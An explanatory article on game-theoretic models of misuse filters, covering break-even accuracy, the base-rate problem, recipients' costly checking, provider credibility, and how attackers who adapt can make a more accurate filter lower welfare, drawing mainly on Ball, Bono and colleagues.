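# Can better misuse classifiers lower welfare when attackers adapt, and how accurate must they be to help?

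## What a misuse classifier does, and when it helps against attackers who do not adapt

A misuse classifier is a program that labels incoming items, such as emails, social network posts or requests to an AI model, as likely malicious or likely legitimate. Email providers use classifiers against spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), social media platforms use them against false claims, and companies that run AI models use them to catch requests for help with things like malicious code. A filter is a classifier plus a rule for what to block, usually everything labeled likely malicious. The recipient is the person who gets what the filter lets through and may spend time and attention checking it before trusting it.

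A more accurate misuse classifier can lower the welfare of the people it protects, because attackers respond to it. A classifier can also be worth nothing until its accuracy passes some threshold, so improvements that leave it below that threshold bring no benefit. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2024), the main source for both claims, derives them from a single game-theoretic model of a filter, a recipient and an attacker, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

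Results of this kind are about equilibrium, which means a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Suppose an email provider blocks flagged messages, recipients open everything else, and a fraudster sends 100 messages a day. If the fraudster would earn more by sending 200, these strategies are not an equilibrium. Once he sends 200, recipients may want to read their mail more carefully and the provider may want to flag more of it, and the adjustments continue until nobody gains from changing again. A game theorist compares two classifiers by comparing the equilibria they lead to. An engineer who tests both on last month's mail leaves out these adjustments and may rank them differently.

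The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action first, and a follower sees it and responds. A provider is a leader if it publishes its blocking rule and cannot go back on it. For this commitment to work, followers must know the rule before they act and believe that the provider will keep to it even when it would later prefer to break it.

None of this machinery is needed when attackers send the same things whatever the filter does. Even in that simpler case, a classifier with fairly low error rates can do more harm than good.

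### Two error rates and a threshold

A misuse classifier can miss malicious items and flag legitimate ones. Its detection rate, π0, is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false alarm rate, π1, is the share of legitimate items it flags. The detection ratio, π0/π1, is how many times as likely a malicious item is to be flagged as a legitimate one. A classifier that flags 60% of malicious items and 15% of legitimate ones has a detection ratio of 4. A classifier that flags at random has a ratio of 1, and its flags give no information about whether an item is malicious.

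Most classifiers compute a score for each item, and someone chooses the threshold above which items are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious items but also flags more legitimate ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) points out that every ROC curve runs from the point where nothing is flagged and both rates are 0 to the point where everything is flagged and both rates are 1. Flagging items at random gives the straight line between those points, so a useful classifier's curve lies above that line.

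A filter can therefore catch more attacks for two different reasons. Its operators may have lowered the threshold, which moves the filter along the same curve and causes more false alarms. Or they may have built a better classifier, with a higher curve, which can raise the detection rate and lower the false alarm rate together. The claim that better classifiers can hurt is about the second kind of change, where both rates improve, which makes it more surprising than the claim that a badly chosen threshold does damage.

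The two rates leave out the base rate, q, which is the share of all incoming items that are malicious. Whether a filter does any good depends heavily on q.

### The break-even rule

Welfare here means the benefit from legitimate use minus the harm from malicious items, the harm from wrongful blocking and the resources used for checking. It excludes the attacker's gain. Ball and colleagues describe the stakes with three numbers. Accepting a legitimate item brings a benefit b. Blocking a legitimate item loses that benefit and does further harm c1, such as a missed deadline when a reminder is blocked. Accepting a malicious item does harm c2. Blocking a malicious item counts as zero.

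Suppose that recipients accept whatever reaches them and spend nothing on checking, and compare a filter that blocks flagged items with no filter at all. Only the flagged items make a difference. Out of all items, a share q·π0 is malicious and flagged, and blocking each of these avoids a harm of c2. A share (1−q)·π1 is legitimate and flagged, and blocking each of these forfeits b and costs c1 on top. The gain per item is

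π0·q·c2 − π1·(1−q)·(b + c1)

and it is positive only when

π0/π1 > ((1−q)/q) · (b + c1)/c2.

The left side describes the classifier, and the right side describes the conditions it works under by multiplying the number of legitimate items per malicious one by the harm of a wrongful block relative to the harm of a miss.

For example, suppose a legitimate item is worth b = 1, losing one does no extra harm (c1 = 0), a malicious item does c2 = 10 of harm, and 1% of items are malicious. There are then 99 legitimate items for each malicious one, and a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful block, so the detection ratio has to exceed 99/10 = 9.9.

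Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are malicious, and recipients gain 1 from each legitimate item and lose 10 to each malicious one. With no filter, their net gain is 890. A filter with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15% prevents a loss of 60 but blocks legitimate items that would have brought a gain of 148.5, so its users are 88.5 worse off than with no filter. A filter with rates of 95% and 5% prevents a loss of 95 and blocks a gain of 49.5, so its users are 45.5 better off. In this example, a filter helps only if its detection rate is more than 9.9 times its false alarm rate, and that ratio is 4 for the first filter and 19 for the second.

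Equivalently, blocking a flagged item is worthwhile when the chance that it is malicious exceeds (b + c1)/(b + c1 + c2), which is 1 in 11 with these numbers, or 9.1%. This form of the rule is often easier to use. Only 3.9% of the items flagged by the weaker filter are malicious, compared with 16.1% for the stronger one. The stronger filter helps even though about five out of six items it flags are benign, because a miss does much more harm than a wrongful block.

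The rule can also be used to set the threshold, if one applies it to each step along the curve rather than to the curve as a whole. For example, a classifier might catch 60% of malicious items at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 80% at 6%. Both settings exceed the required ratio of 9.9, with ratios of 30 and about 13. But moving from the first to the second adds 20 percentage points of detection for 4 points of false alarms, a ratio of only 5. Per 1,000 items, the move stops 2 more malicious items, a benefit equal to 20 legitimate items, but blocks 39.6 more legitimate ones. The stricter setting is therefore worse than the looser one by the equivalent of 19.6 legitimate items, though still better than no filter.

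Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a decision tree to derive the same condition for programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. They also add an upper limit on the base rate, because when malicious items are very common, even unflagged items are so often malicious that it is best to let nothing through. In the running example, the weaker filter is useful only if between 2.4% and 17.5% of items are malicious, and the stronger one only if between 0.5% and 65.5% are. Better accuracy widens the range of base rates at which a filter is useful, but only a perfect classifier could be useful at every base rate.

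This is why Ulvila and Gaffney object to grading detectors by the area under the ROC curve, a popular single-number summary of accuracy. The area ignores the base rate and the costs of errors, so it cannot show whether a detector is worth running in a given setting. Their alternative, expected cost, requires estimates of the cost of a false alarm and of a miss. They concede that companies are reluctant to share such figures and that industry surveys are a poor substitute for an organisation's own records. The figures also depend on what the filter does with a flagged item. A false alarm does much less harm if the message goes to a spam folder than if it is deleted, because the owner can recover it. But a correct flag is also less valuable, since some people will open the folder and fall for the fraud. Ball and colleagues leave such intermediate options out of their model, in which a filter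 either blocks an item or forwards it.

### Why rare attacks demand very low false alarm rates

At a base rate of 1% the bar is 9.9, and many classifiers could clear it. The difficulty is that in many settings attacks are far rarer than that, and the bar rises almost in proportion. With the same costs as before:

| Malicious share of items | Detection ratio needed | Highest useful false alarm rate, if the classifier catches every attack |
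|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 10.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 999.9 | 0.10% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4,999.9 | 0.02% |

The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so once it is reasonably high, nearly all further improvement in the ratio has to come from fewer false alarms.

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection, starting with a medical example. In it, a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive vastly outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

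Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, which writes about 1,000,000 log records a day. Two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000, the last row of the table. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it catches every intrusion and its false alarm rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even though it is right about 99.9% of innocent records. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his target, though a few came close to it. Those systems are now more than 25 years old, but the same arithmetic still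 applies.

Axelsson's target is much stricter than the break-even rule, however. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a detector that catches every intrusion in his installation would break even at a false alarm rate of 2 in 10,000, twenty times his figure. He set the lower rate because alarms in his installation go to a single security officer with other duties, and he feared that an officer who sees mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them all. He had no experiments from computer security to support this, and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. A filter that blocks automatically doesn't depend on an officer's attention, so it can be judged by the harm from misses and false alarms, and the share of its alarms that are real may be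 quite low.

Ulvila and Gaffney use data from a 1998 evaluation that a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran for DARPA, the US military's research agency. It included 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, a base rate of about 1 in 15,000. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best setting for one of their detectors catches 72% of intrusions and raises a false alarm in 0.015% of innocent sessions. Only about a quarter of its alarms would be real, but the average cost per session would still fall from 0.033 to 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm. The figure of 500 is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it.

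The base-rate argument correctly shows that only a small share of flags will be right when attacks are rare, but this alone does not settle whether a classifier is worth having. That also depends on the harm of a missed attack, which for the gravest kinds of misuse may be thousands of times the harm of a wrongful block. An operator must also decide what to do with a flag that is probably wrong. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly and that ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise.

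### Why a lone decision-maker cannot lose from a better signal

In the running example, the 60%/15% filter did damage because its rule required blocking every flagged item. Someone who knew the error rates, the base rate and the costs, and was free to ignore the flags, would see that only 3.9% of flags are correct. They would let everything through and end up with 890, the same as with no classifier. With the 95%/5% classifier, they would block the flagged items and reach 935.5. The weaker classifier is therefore worth 0 to them and the stronger one 45.5.

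An accuracy threshold appears here even though attackers do not adapt. Improvements that leave the detection ratio below 9.9 change nothing, because the sensible response is still to ignore the classifier. Above 9.9, each further improvement has value. Ball and colleagues find similar barriers when recipients can check items for themselves.

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result that explains why none of the values are negative. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" for any source of evidence whose results depend on the true state of the world, which includes a classifier's flag. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any result attainable with the other is also attainable with it. For two possible states, such as malicious and legitimate, he showed that this holds exactly when one can imitate the less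 informative experiment by adding noise to the more informative one. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) expresses the two-state comparison in terms of the two kinds of error.

The owner of the 95%/5% classifier can imitate the weaker one by keeping each flag with probability 62.5% and adding a flag to each unflagged item with probability 12.5%. This flags 60% of malicious items (0.95 × 62.5% + 0.05 × 12.5%) and 15% of legitimate items (0.05 × 62.5% + 0.95 × 12.5%), which is statistically the same as using the weaker classifier. The owner of the better classifier therefore has every option that the owner of the weaker one has, plus others, and extra options cannot make a lone decision-maker worse off. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the general result that every decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules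 of probability weakly prefers the more informative experiment, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake.

"Weakly" means the two classifiers may do equally well, as with the two useless classifiers on the same side of 9.9. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) stresses that the guarantee applies to people who choose the best action for whatever belief they end up with. Under a fixed rule, more informative data can hurt. Suppose a classifier flags 4% of malicious items and 1% of legitimate ones. It is less informative than the 60%/15% classifier, because it is equivalent to that classifier with fourteen of every fifteen flags discarded at random. If the rule is to block every flagged item, the loss is 5.9 per 1,000 items with the less informative classifier and 88.5 with the more informative one.

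A company is in that position if it blocks whatever its classifier flags without asking whether the flags justify blocking. Recipients can't correct the mistake either, because they never see the blocked items. Ball and colleagues treat this as a distinguishing feature of their model. The filter's choice changes what people believe about the items that reach them, as any signal would, but it also has direct consequences.

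The owner's freedom to choose how to use a better classifier is not enough once other people react. The imitation argument assumes that nothing else changes while the owner decides, and in particular that the base rate stays at 1%. But attackers respond to what they expect the filter to do, not to the options a defender has in reserve. To get the old outcome back, a defender would have to convince them that the better flags will go unused, despite having every reason to use them. This problem arises only when interests are opposed. Ball and colleagues find that a better classifier never hurts either party when the filter and the recipient want the same thing and the attacker's behaviour is fixed, but that it can when the attacker chooses how much to send.

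In the running example, with 990 legitimate items and 10 malicious ones, welfare is 935.5 with the 95%/5% filter and 890 without it. One malicious item in twenty gets through the filter and does 10 of harm, so each additional malicious item sent lowers welfare by 0.5 on average. If attackers respond to the filter by sending 101 malicious items instead of 10, the gain of 45.5 is gone.

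## How accurate a filter must be when recipients can check for themselves

Recipients, like attackers, respond to a filter. They decide how carefully to read what reaches them, and the better they think the filter is, the less they need to check. Ball and colleagues first study this response on its own, holding the base rate q fixed.

The model has two players, the recipient and the provider, who runs the filter. The provider sees whether the classifier has flagged an item, then blocks or forwards it. The recipient chooses how closely to check forwarded items, then accepts or ignores each one. Ignoring an item has the same consequences as blocking it. Both players know the base rate and the classifier's error rates, but neither sees the other's choice before making their own.

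The stakes b, c1 and c2 are the same as before, and the one new number is λ, the cost of checking. The worked figures below come from putting b = 1, c1 = 0, c2 = 10 and λ = 4 into the paper's formulas, and are not in the paper itself.

### What checking costs

The model of checking comes from rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. The theory assumes that people cannot process all the information available to them but can choose what to attend to (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*). Someone who gets an odd email from their bank can glance at the sender's address, read the whole message closely or phone the branch. In the model, the recipient chooses any error rates for the check rather than a particular method, and a check that removes more uncertainty takes more effort.

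If a recipient thinks an item is malicious with probability p, the entropy −p·ln(p) − (1−p)·ln(1−p) measures their uncertainty. It is zero when the recipient is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the odds are even. The average fall in entropy from a check is its mutual information, and checking reduces the recipient's payoff by λ times that amount. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes λ as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information. With λ = 4, settling an even-odds question for certain would reduce the payoff by 2.8, nearly three times what a legitimate item is worth. Recipients in this example therefore check only partially and make mistakes.

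### When recipients accept, check or ignore

The recipient's best response depends on the filter only through the share of forwarded items that are malicious. Ball and colleagues find two cut-offs for this share:

qH = (e^(b/λ) − e^(−c1/λ)) / (e^(b/λ) − e^(−(c1+c2)/λ))

qL = qH · e^(−c2/λ)

Up to qL (about 1.94% in the example), the recipient accepts everything without checking. Between qL and qH (about 23.6%), checking is worthwhile. Above qH, the recipient ignores everything without checking.

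Ignoring everything can be the best choice even when more than three-quarters of it is legitimate, because with these stakes accepting an item only makes sense if the chance that it is malicious is below 1 in 11. When 30% of forwarded items are malicious, it takes a lot of checking to become that confident about any of them, and the legitimate items found this way are not worth the effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of an employer whose prior impression of an applicant is strong enough to hire or reject them without looking further. According to *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017), an important feature of the theory is that some options are never chosen, whatever the truth turns out to be.

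Ball and colleagues take the recipient's behaviour between the cut-offs from Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, which shows that distinguishing between two findings that lead to the same action wastes effort. The recipient therefore needs only two findings, one for accepting and one for ignoring. In the filter model, after the best check, the recipient puts the probability that an item is malicious at either qL, and accepts it, or qH, and ignores it.

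Suppose 100 of 1,000 forwarded items are malicious. Accepting them all would bring a net loss of 100, and ignoring them all would bring nothing. With the best check, the recipient accepts 616 of the 900 legitimate items and 12 of the 100 malicious ones. The net benefit is 494 before subtracting 247 for checking, which leaves 247. The recipient rejects 88% of the malicious items but also 32% of the legitimate ones.

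The range in which people check narrows as checking gets harder. It runs from 0.003% to 63% when λ is 1, but only from 7.0% to 11.5% when λ is 20. As λ grows very large, both ends approach 9.1%, or 1 in 11, where someone unable to check would switch from accepting everything to ignoring everything.

### The two barriers

Suppose first that the provider cares about exactly what the recipient cares about, including the burden of checking. The two then act like a single decision-maker, so, as Ball and colleagues show, a better classifier never lowers welfare. Recipients check less as the filter improves, but only when checking less is worth the added risk to them.

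This result concerns the best equilibrium, and worse ones can exist. If 30% of items are malicious, recipients who expect no blocking are right to ignore everything. The provider then gains nothing by blocking flagged items, because nobody reads the rest. No improvement to the classifier ends this equilibrium unless expectations change too. The equilibrium disappears if the provider moves first and recipients can see what it does.

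Even in the best equilibrium, a better classifier may bring no benefit. Ball and colleagues identify two barriers that it has to pass, which one can call the attention barrier and the blocking barrier. Both depend on how many malicious items are left after filtering. If the provider blocks everything flagged, the malicious share of what remains is

qdif = q(1−π0) / (q(1−π0) + (1−q)(1−π1)).

To pass the attention barrier, a filter must remove enough malicious items for recipients to pay attention to what it forwards, which means that qdif must be below qH. Suppose 30% of items are malicious and the false alarm rate is 15%. With no filter, recipients ignore everything. A filter that catches 30% of malicious items reduces their share of forwarded items only to 26.1%, so recipients still ignore everything. The filter has no value until its detection rate passes about 39%.

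**The blocking barrier.** Blocking flagged items must also be better than forwarding everything and letting recipients screen it. This barrier matters only when the base rate is below qH, because above qH recipients would ignore an unfiltered stream anyway. If 5% of items are malicious, the false alarm rate is 15%, and recipients accept everything, the filter breaks even at a detection rate of 28.5%. If recipients can check items, they will catch some of the malicious ones themselves, so the filter adds less and needs a detection rate of about 38% to make up for the legitimate items it blocks.

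When the base rate is below qL, recipients accept everything unchecked even without a filter, and the blocking barrier is the same as the break-even rule. The base rate is below qL in the earlier example with 1% malicious items, so letting recipients check at λ = 4 changes nothing there.

The next table shows the detection rate a filter needs, at a false alarm rate of 15%, before it has any value.

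| Malicious share of all items | Recipients cannot check | Recipients can check (λ = 4) | Barrier that applies when they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | Impossible | Blocking |
| 5% | 29% | 38% | Blocking |
| 10% | 24% | 25% | Blocking |
| 20% | 66% | 17% | Blocking |
| 30% | 80% | 39% | Attention |
| 50% | 92% | 74% | Attention |

When attacks are fairly uncommon, a filter is harder to justify if recipients can check items themselves, because checking substitutes for filtering. When attacks are common, the ability to check makes a filter much easier to justify, because the filter only has to remove enough malicious items to make the rest worth checking. Recipients who cannot check accept nothing unless less than 9.1% of the stream is malicious, whereas recipients who can check will start work on a stream that is 23.6% malicious.

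A sufficiently accurate filter always passes both barriers. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any stakes and base rate, there is a detection rate below 100% and a false alarm rate above zero such that every filter with a higher detection rate and a lower false alarm rate is useful. How close these thresholds are to perfect depends on the case. In the first row of the table, even a filter with a 100% detection rate is useful only if its false alarm rate is about 10% or less.

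### How much improvements are worth past the barriers

Passing a barrier does not mean that the next improvement is worth much. While recipients are still checking, a small increase in the detection rate raises welfare per incoming item at a rate of

q · λ · ln(qH/qdif).

At the attention barrier, qdif equals qH, so the logarithm is zero. The benefit then grows as the filter gets better. Once qdif falls below qL and recipients stop checking, the rate settles at q·c2, the full harm that each additional catch prevents. Here is the example with 30% malicious items and a false alarm rate of 15%:

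| Detection rate | Malicious share of forwarded items | What recipients do | Welfare per 1,000 items | Malicious items accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.1% | Ignore everything | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20.1% | Check | 10 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 16.8% | Check | 40 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 9.2% | Check | 186 | 8.5 |
| 90% | 4.8% | Check | 333 | 10.5 |
| 98% | 1.0% | Accept everything | 535 | 6.0 |

Raising the filter's accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 30 to welfare, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 147. A company that estimated the value of further work from the gains of its first useful improvements would stop too early.

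The last column shows that the number of successful attacks can be a misleading measure of a filter. As the detection rate rises from 39% to 96%, recipients accept more malicious items. While they check, 1.94% of what they accept is malicious, however good the filter is, so successful attacks rise with the number of items accepted. Welfare still improves because recipients also accept more legitimate items, 532 per 1,000 at a detection rate of 90% compared with 221 at 60%.

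### When the provider ignores the cost of checking

A provider may not care how much time recipients spend checking. Ball and colleagues give the example of platforms that compete on performance benchmarks and so care only about detection rates. They model this by giving the provider the same payoff as the recipient, except that time spent checking doesn't reduce it. Such a provider would like recipients to check more than they want to, and it can use their attention by forwarding items it should have blocked.

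Suppose 30% of items are malicious, and a filter has a detection rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 15%. Recipients who believe that the provider blocks everything flagged expect 21.7% of forwarded items to be malicious. This is just below qH, so they check items and accept only the few that look safest, about 11% of the legitimate ones and 0.8% of the malicious ones.

Now suppose the provider also forwards the flagged items, without telling recipients they were flagged. Out of 1,000 items, the filter flags 105 legitimate and 135 malicious ones. Recipients check these as they do everything else, and accept about 11.6 of the legitimate items and 1.07 of the malicious ones. The benefit is 11.6 and the harm is 10.7, so the provider gains slightly, but recipients have 240 more items to check.

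Recipients anticipate this. If the provider forwards everything, 30% of items will be malicious, so recipients ignore everything and both sides end up with nothing. Both would do better if the provider blocked flagged items and recipients checked the rest, but the provider's promise to block is not believable. Ball and colleagues prove that without a believable promise, every equilibrium is worse for both sides than that outcome.

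The promise becomes believable when flagged items are so likely to be malicious that the provider itself would rather not forward them. The condition is

π0(1−π1) / (π1(1−π0)) > Λ, where Λ = ((b + c1)/c2) · (1−qL)/qL.

The left side compares the odds that a flagged item is malicious with the odds that an unflagged one is. The right side is about 5.06 in the example. Among the unflagged items that recipients accept, 1.94% are malicious, or about 1 for every 50.6 legitimate ones. Slipping in flagged items is worthwhile as long as recipients accept fewer than 1 malicious flagged item for every 10 legitimate flagged ones. Since the same check applies to both groups, this holds when the odds for flagged items are less than 50.6/10 = 5.06 times the odds for unflagged ones.

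The ratio is 4.6 for the filter with a 45% detection rate and a 15% false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate stays at 15%, the ratio passes 5.06 and the filter becomes useful when the detection rate reaches about 47%, compared with 39% when the provider cares about checking costs. Above the 47% threshold, blocking flagged items is an equilibrium that both sides prefer to any other, and further improvements benefit both.

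As long as recipients check, each extra percentage point of detection is worth about 8.3 per 1,000 items to the provider. It is worth only about 1.4 to recipients just above the threshold, but about 19 at a detection rate of 90%. This provider therefore overvalues early improvements and undervalues later ones.

In this example, recipients lose at most about 6 per 1,000 items from the provider's lack of credibility. The loss can be much larger when checking takes less effort. If λ falls from 4 to 3, the attention barrier falls from 39% to 19%, because recipients are willing to check a dirtier stream. But Λ rises from 5.06 to 9.5, because recipients who check more carefully make it safer for the provider to forward suspicious items. The promise becomes believable at a detection rate of 63% instead of 47%, and just below 63% recipients lose about 100 per 1,000 items.

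This complicates the advice Ball and colleagues draw from their model, which is to consider reducing the cost of checking, for instance through training, as well as improving filters. With a detection rate of 50%, lowering the checking cost λ from 4 to 3 would raise welfare from 10 to 47 if the provider cared about that cost. If the provider does not, welfare falls from 10 to 0, because the provider can no longer credibly promise to block. Recipients would be better off than they were at 4 only once λ fell to about 2.4, and by then they would be checking the unfiltered stream themselves. Ball and colleagues leave open which interventions are worthwhile.

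A provider that ignores the cost of checking does not always cause trouble. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning adviser who chooses what information to make available to someone who finds it costly to process. The adviser ignores that cost, yet when there are only two possible states, such as malicious and legitimate, the adviser does best to reveal everything. However, the adviser only informs and commits to a policy in advance, while the provider in the filter model blocks items and cannot commit to a policy.

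This suggests labeling flagged items instead of blocking them. With the 45%/15% filter, 56% of flagged items are malicious, so recipients would ignore those and check the rest, the outcome the provider could not promise before. But labels solve the problem only if the provider can't remove them, since it would be tempted to pass off flagged items as clean for the same reason it would be tempted to forward them.

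### How far the barriers depend on the model's assumptions

The classifier in the model gives a yes-or-no answer, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge is a key simplification. The barriers depend heavily on this simplification, because a provider whose classifier produces a score can move the threshold. Suppose a classifier catches 30% of malicious items at a false alarm rate of 15%, and 99% at a false alarm rate of 80%. If 30% of items are malicious, the first setting is worthless. The second forwards 143 of every 1,000 items, of which 3 are malicious, and welfare is 110. A provider might use a setting like this to let through only messages from familiar senders. The 39% barrier therefore applies to filters with a false alarm rate of 15%, and a classifier that falls short of it may still be useful at a different threshold.

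More generally, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz observed in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worth nothing because it does not change anyone's decision. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that this depends on the form the information takes. Even a small amount has value if the decision-maker gets it in its most useful form, which is often a signal that rarely appears but settles the decision when it does. A classifier that is mediocre on average may provide such a signal in its most extreme scores, but a single yes-or-no flag can hide it.

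The claim that better filters do no harm depends less on the form of the checking cost. Ball and colleagues extend part of that result to a broad class of cost functions, in which the cost rises increasingly fast with the precision of the check and is zero only for an uninformative check. A better filter still strictly raises welfare whenever blocking flagged items is the best policy and recipients do some checking. The proof assumes that the provider cares about checking costs and does not randomise, and it does not cover the credibility problem. The formulas for qL, qH and Λ apply only to the entropy cost.

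The attention barrier also requires that even the briefest check take real effort. Whitmeyer shows that the first bit of well-chosen information always has some value, so if a first glance took almost no effort, recipients would always look instead of ignoring everything. The attention barrier would then disappear, though the blocking barrier could remain.

Experiments give some reason to doubt the entropy cost. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe studies in which people judged numbers of balls. Telling 49 balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but the entropy cost treats these tasks as equally difficult. For email, this would make a perfect imitation of a bank's message no harder to spot than a clumsy one. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a tractable benchmark and argue that many qualitative conclusions do not depend on it. They also expect rational inattention to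 fit repeated decisions better than sudden, unfamiliar ones, so it is more plausible for sorting everyday mail than for spotting a rare, carefully targeted fraud.

Finally, the model assumes that recipients know how common attacks are. The theory also works with mistaken beliefs, but Maćkowiak and colleagues warn that these can do more damage than usual, because people also use them to decide how much attention to give. Suppose recipients of an unfiltered stream think that 1% of items are malicious when the true share is 10%. They accept everything without checking and lose 100 per 1,000 items, when they could have gained 247 by checking. Because they do not check, they have little chance to notice their mistake in time.

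## How a better filter can lower welfare when attackers respond

The analysis of the two barriers assumed a fixed base rate. Ball and colleagues then add an attacker who chooses how many malicious items to send and wants recipients to accept as many as possible. Sending them takes him no money or effort. The provider cares about everything the recipients care about, including the burden of checking, so any harm in this version comes from the attacker's response and not from a conflict between the provider and its users.

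The attacker chooses how many malicious items to send, and at the same time the provider chooses whether to block flagged items. Recipients then see how many malicious items were sent, but not the provider's choice, and decide how carefully to check. The example keeps the same stakes (b = 1, c1 = 0, c2 = 10 and λ = 4). Because the number of malicious items now varies, the figures below are per 1,000 legitimate items.

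### How much the attacker sends

With no filter, if the attacker sends 10 malicious items, recipients accept everything without checking and all 10 succeed, so he gains by sending more. But recipients begin to check once malicious items make up more than qL, or 1.94%, of what they receive, and he reaches that threshold at 19.8 malicious items.

| Malicious items sent | What recipients do | Legitimate items accepted | Malicious items accepted |
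|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accept everything | 1,000 | 10 |
| 19.8 | Accept everything | 1,000 | 19.8 |
| 50 | Check | 896 | 17.7 |
| 111 | Check | 685 | 13.5 |
| 200 | Check | 378 | 7.5 |
| 310 | Ignore everything | 0 | 0 |

Past 19.8, the more the attacker sends, the fewer successes he gets. When recipients check, the malicious share of what they accept stays at 1.94%, so the attacker gets one success for about every 50.6 legitimate items they accept. As the malicious share of the stream rises, recipients accept fewer legitimate items, and his successes fall in proportion. He therefore does best by sending as much as he can without causing anyone to check.

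It follows that recipients never check in equilibrium, which is the first of the paper's two main results (Theorem 6.1). Ball and colleagues describe the recipients' attention as a deterrent. It limits the number of attacks even though recipients never use it, because the attacker knows they would start checking if he sent more.

The same reasoning applies behind a filter. A provider that blocks flagged items lets through a share 1−π0 of the malicious items and a share 1−π1 of the legitimate ones. To bring the malicious share of forwarded items back up to qL, the attacker multiplies his volume by

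(1−π1)/(1−π0).

This is about 2.1 for the 60%/15% filter and 19 for the 95%/5% filter. As long as a filter misses some attacks, the attacker can make up for the blocked ones by sending more, and 1.94% of what recipients receive is malicious.

### When the provider has to start blocking

If the provider blocks nothing, recipients gain 1,000 from the legitimate items and lose 198 to the 19.8 malicious ones, so welfare is 802, or about 0.802 per legitimate item. This is an equilibrium only if the provider has no incentive to start blocking flagged items. Since recipients accept everything, the break-even rule applies, with qL as the base rate. Blocking is worthwhile when the detection ratio exceeds Λ, the same threshold of 5.06 used to determine whether a provider's promise to block was believable.

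The 60%/15% filter has a detection ratio of 4. Using it would stop 11.9 malicious items, which saves 119, but also block 150 legitimate ones. The provider therefore forwards everything, and welfare stays at 802.

With the 95%/5% filter, the ratio is 19. Blocking would stop 18.8 of the 19.8 malicious items, saving 188, and lose 50 legitimate items. Welfare would rise to 940, so a provider that cares about its users will block.

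But 940 is not an equilibrium. Only about one malicious item now gets through for every 950 legitimate ones, so the attacker can send many more before recipients start checking. He raises his volume 19-fold, from 19.8 to 376. The filter lets 18.8 of these through, and recipients accept them all. Recipients gain 950 from legitimate items and lose 188 to malicious ones, for a net gain of 762, or about 0.762 per legitimate item.

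Turning the filter off would not restore welfare to 802. Recipients don't see the provider's choice, so they would still accept whatever arrives, including all 376 malicious items, and welfare would fall to about −2,760. Blocking is now clearly the provider's best response, but the attacker sends so many malicious items only because he expects the provider to block.

A test of the better filter on the old stream of mail would have shown an improvement of 138, but once the attacker adjusts, the result is a loss of 40.

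### Where the loss comes from

Recipients end up with one malicious item for every 50.6 legitimate ones whether or not the provider blocks. Each legitimate item that reaches them is therefore worth b, minus the harm from the malicious items that come with it, or

b − c2·qL/(1−qL),

which is 0.802 in the example. Blocking reduces the number of legitimate items that reach recipients by a share π1, and each of those wrongful blocks also costs c1. Compared with forwarding everything, blocking lowers welfare per legitimate item by

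π1 · (b + c1 − c2·qL/(1−qL)).

For the 95%/5% filter, this is 0.05 × 0.802, or about 0.04. The filter wrongly blocks 50 of every 1,000 legitimate items. Each would have brought a benefit of 1, but the attacker would also have used it as cover for 0.0198 more malicious items, doing 0.198 of harm, so the net loss per blocked item is 0.802.

The expression in brackets is always positive. When a share qL of items is malicious, recipients strictly prefer accepting everything to ignoring everything, because qL is well below the share at which they would be indifferent. Ball and colleagues use this to show that welfare is lower in the equilibrium with blocking than in the one without, for any error rates strictly between 0 and 1.

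The detection rate does not appear in the formula. It affects whether the provider blocks and how much the attacker sends, but once the provider is blocking, catching a larger share of attacks does not raise welfare because the attacker replaces every additional item caught. Only the false alarm rate matters, and the loss disappears as that rate approaches zero.

The attacker also ends up slightly worse off, with 18.8 successes instead of 19.8, because he has less legitimate mail to hide among. Counting his gains in welfare would therefore make the better filter look even worse.

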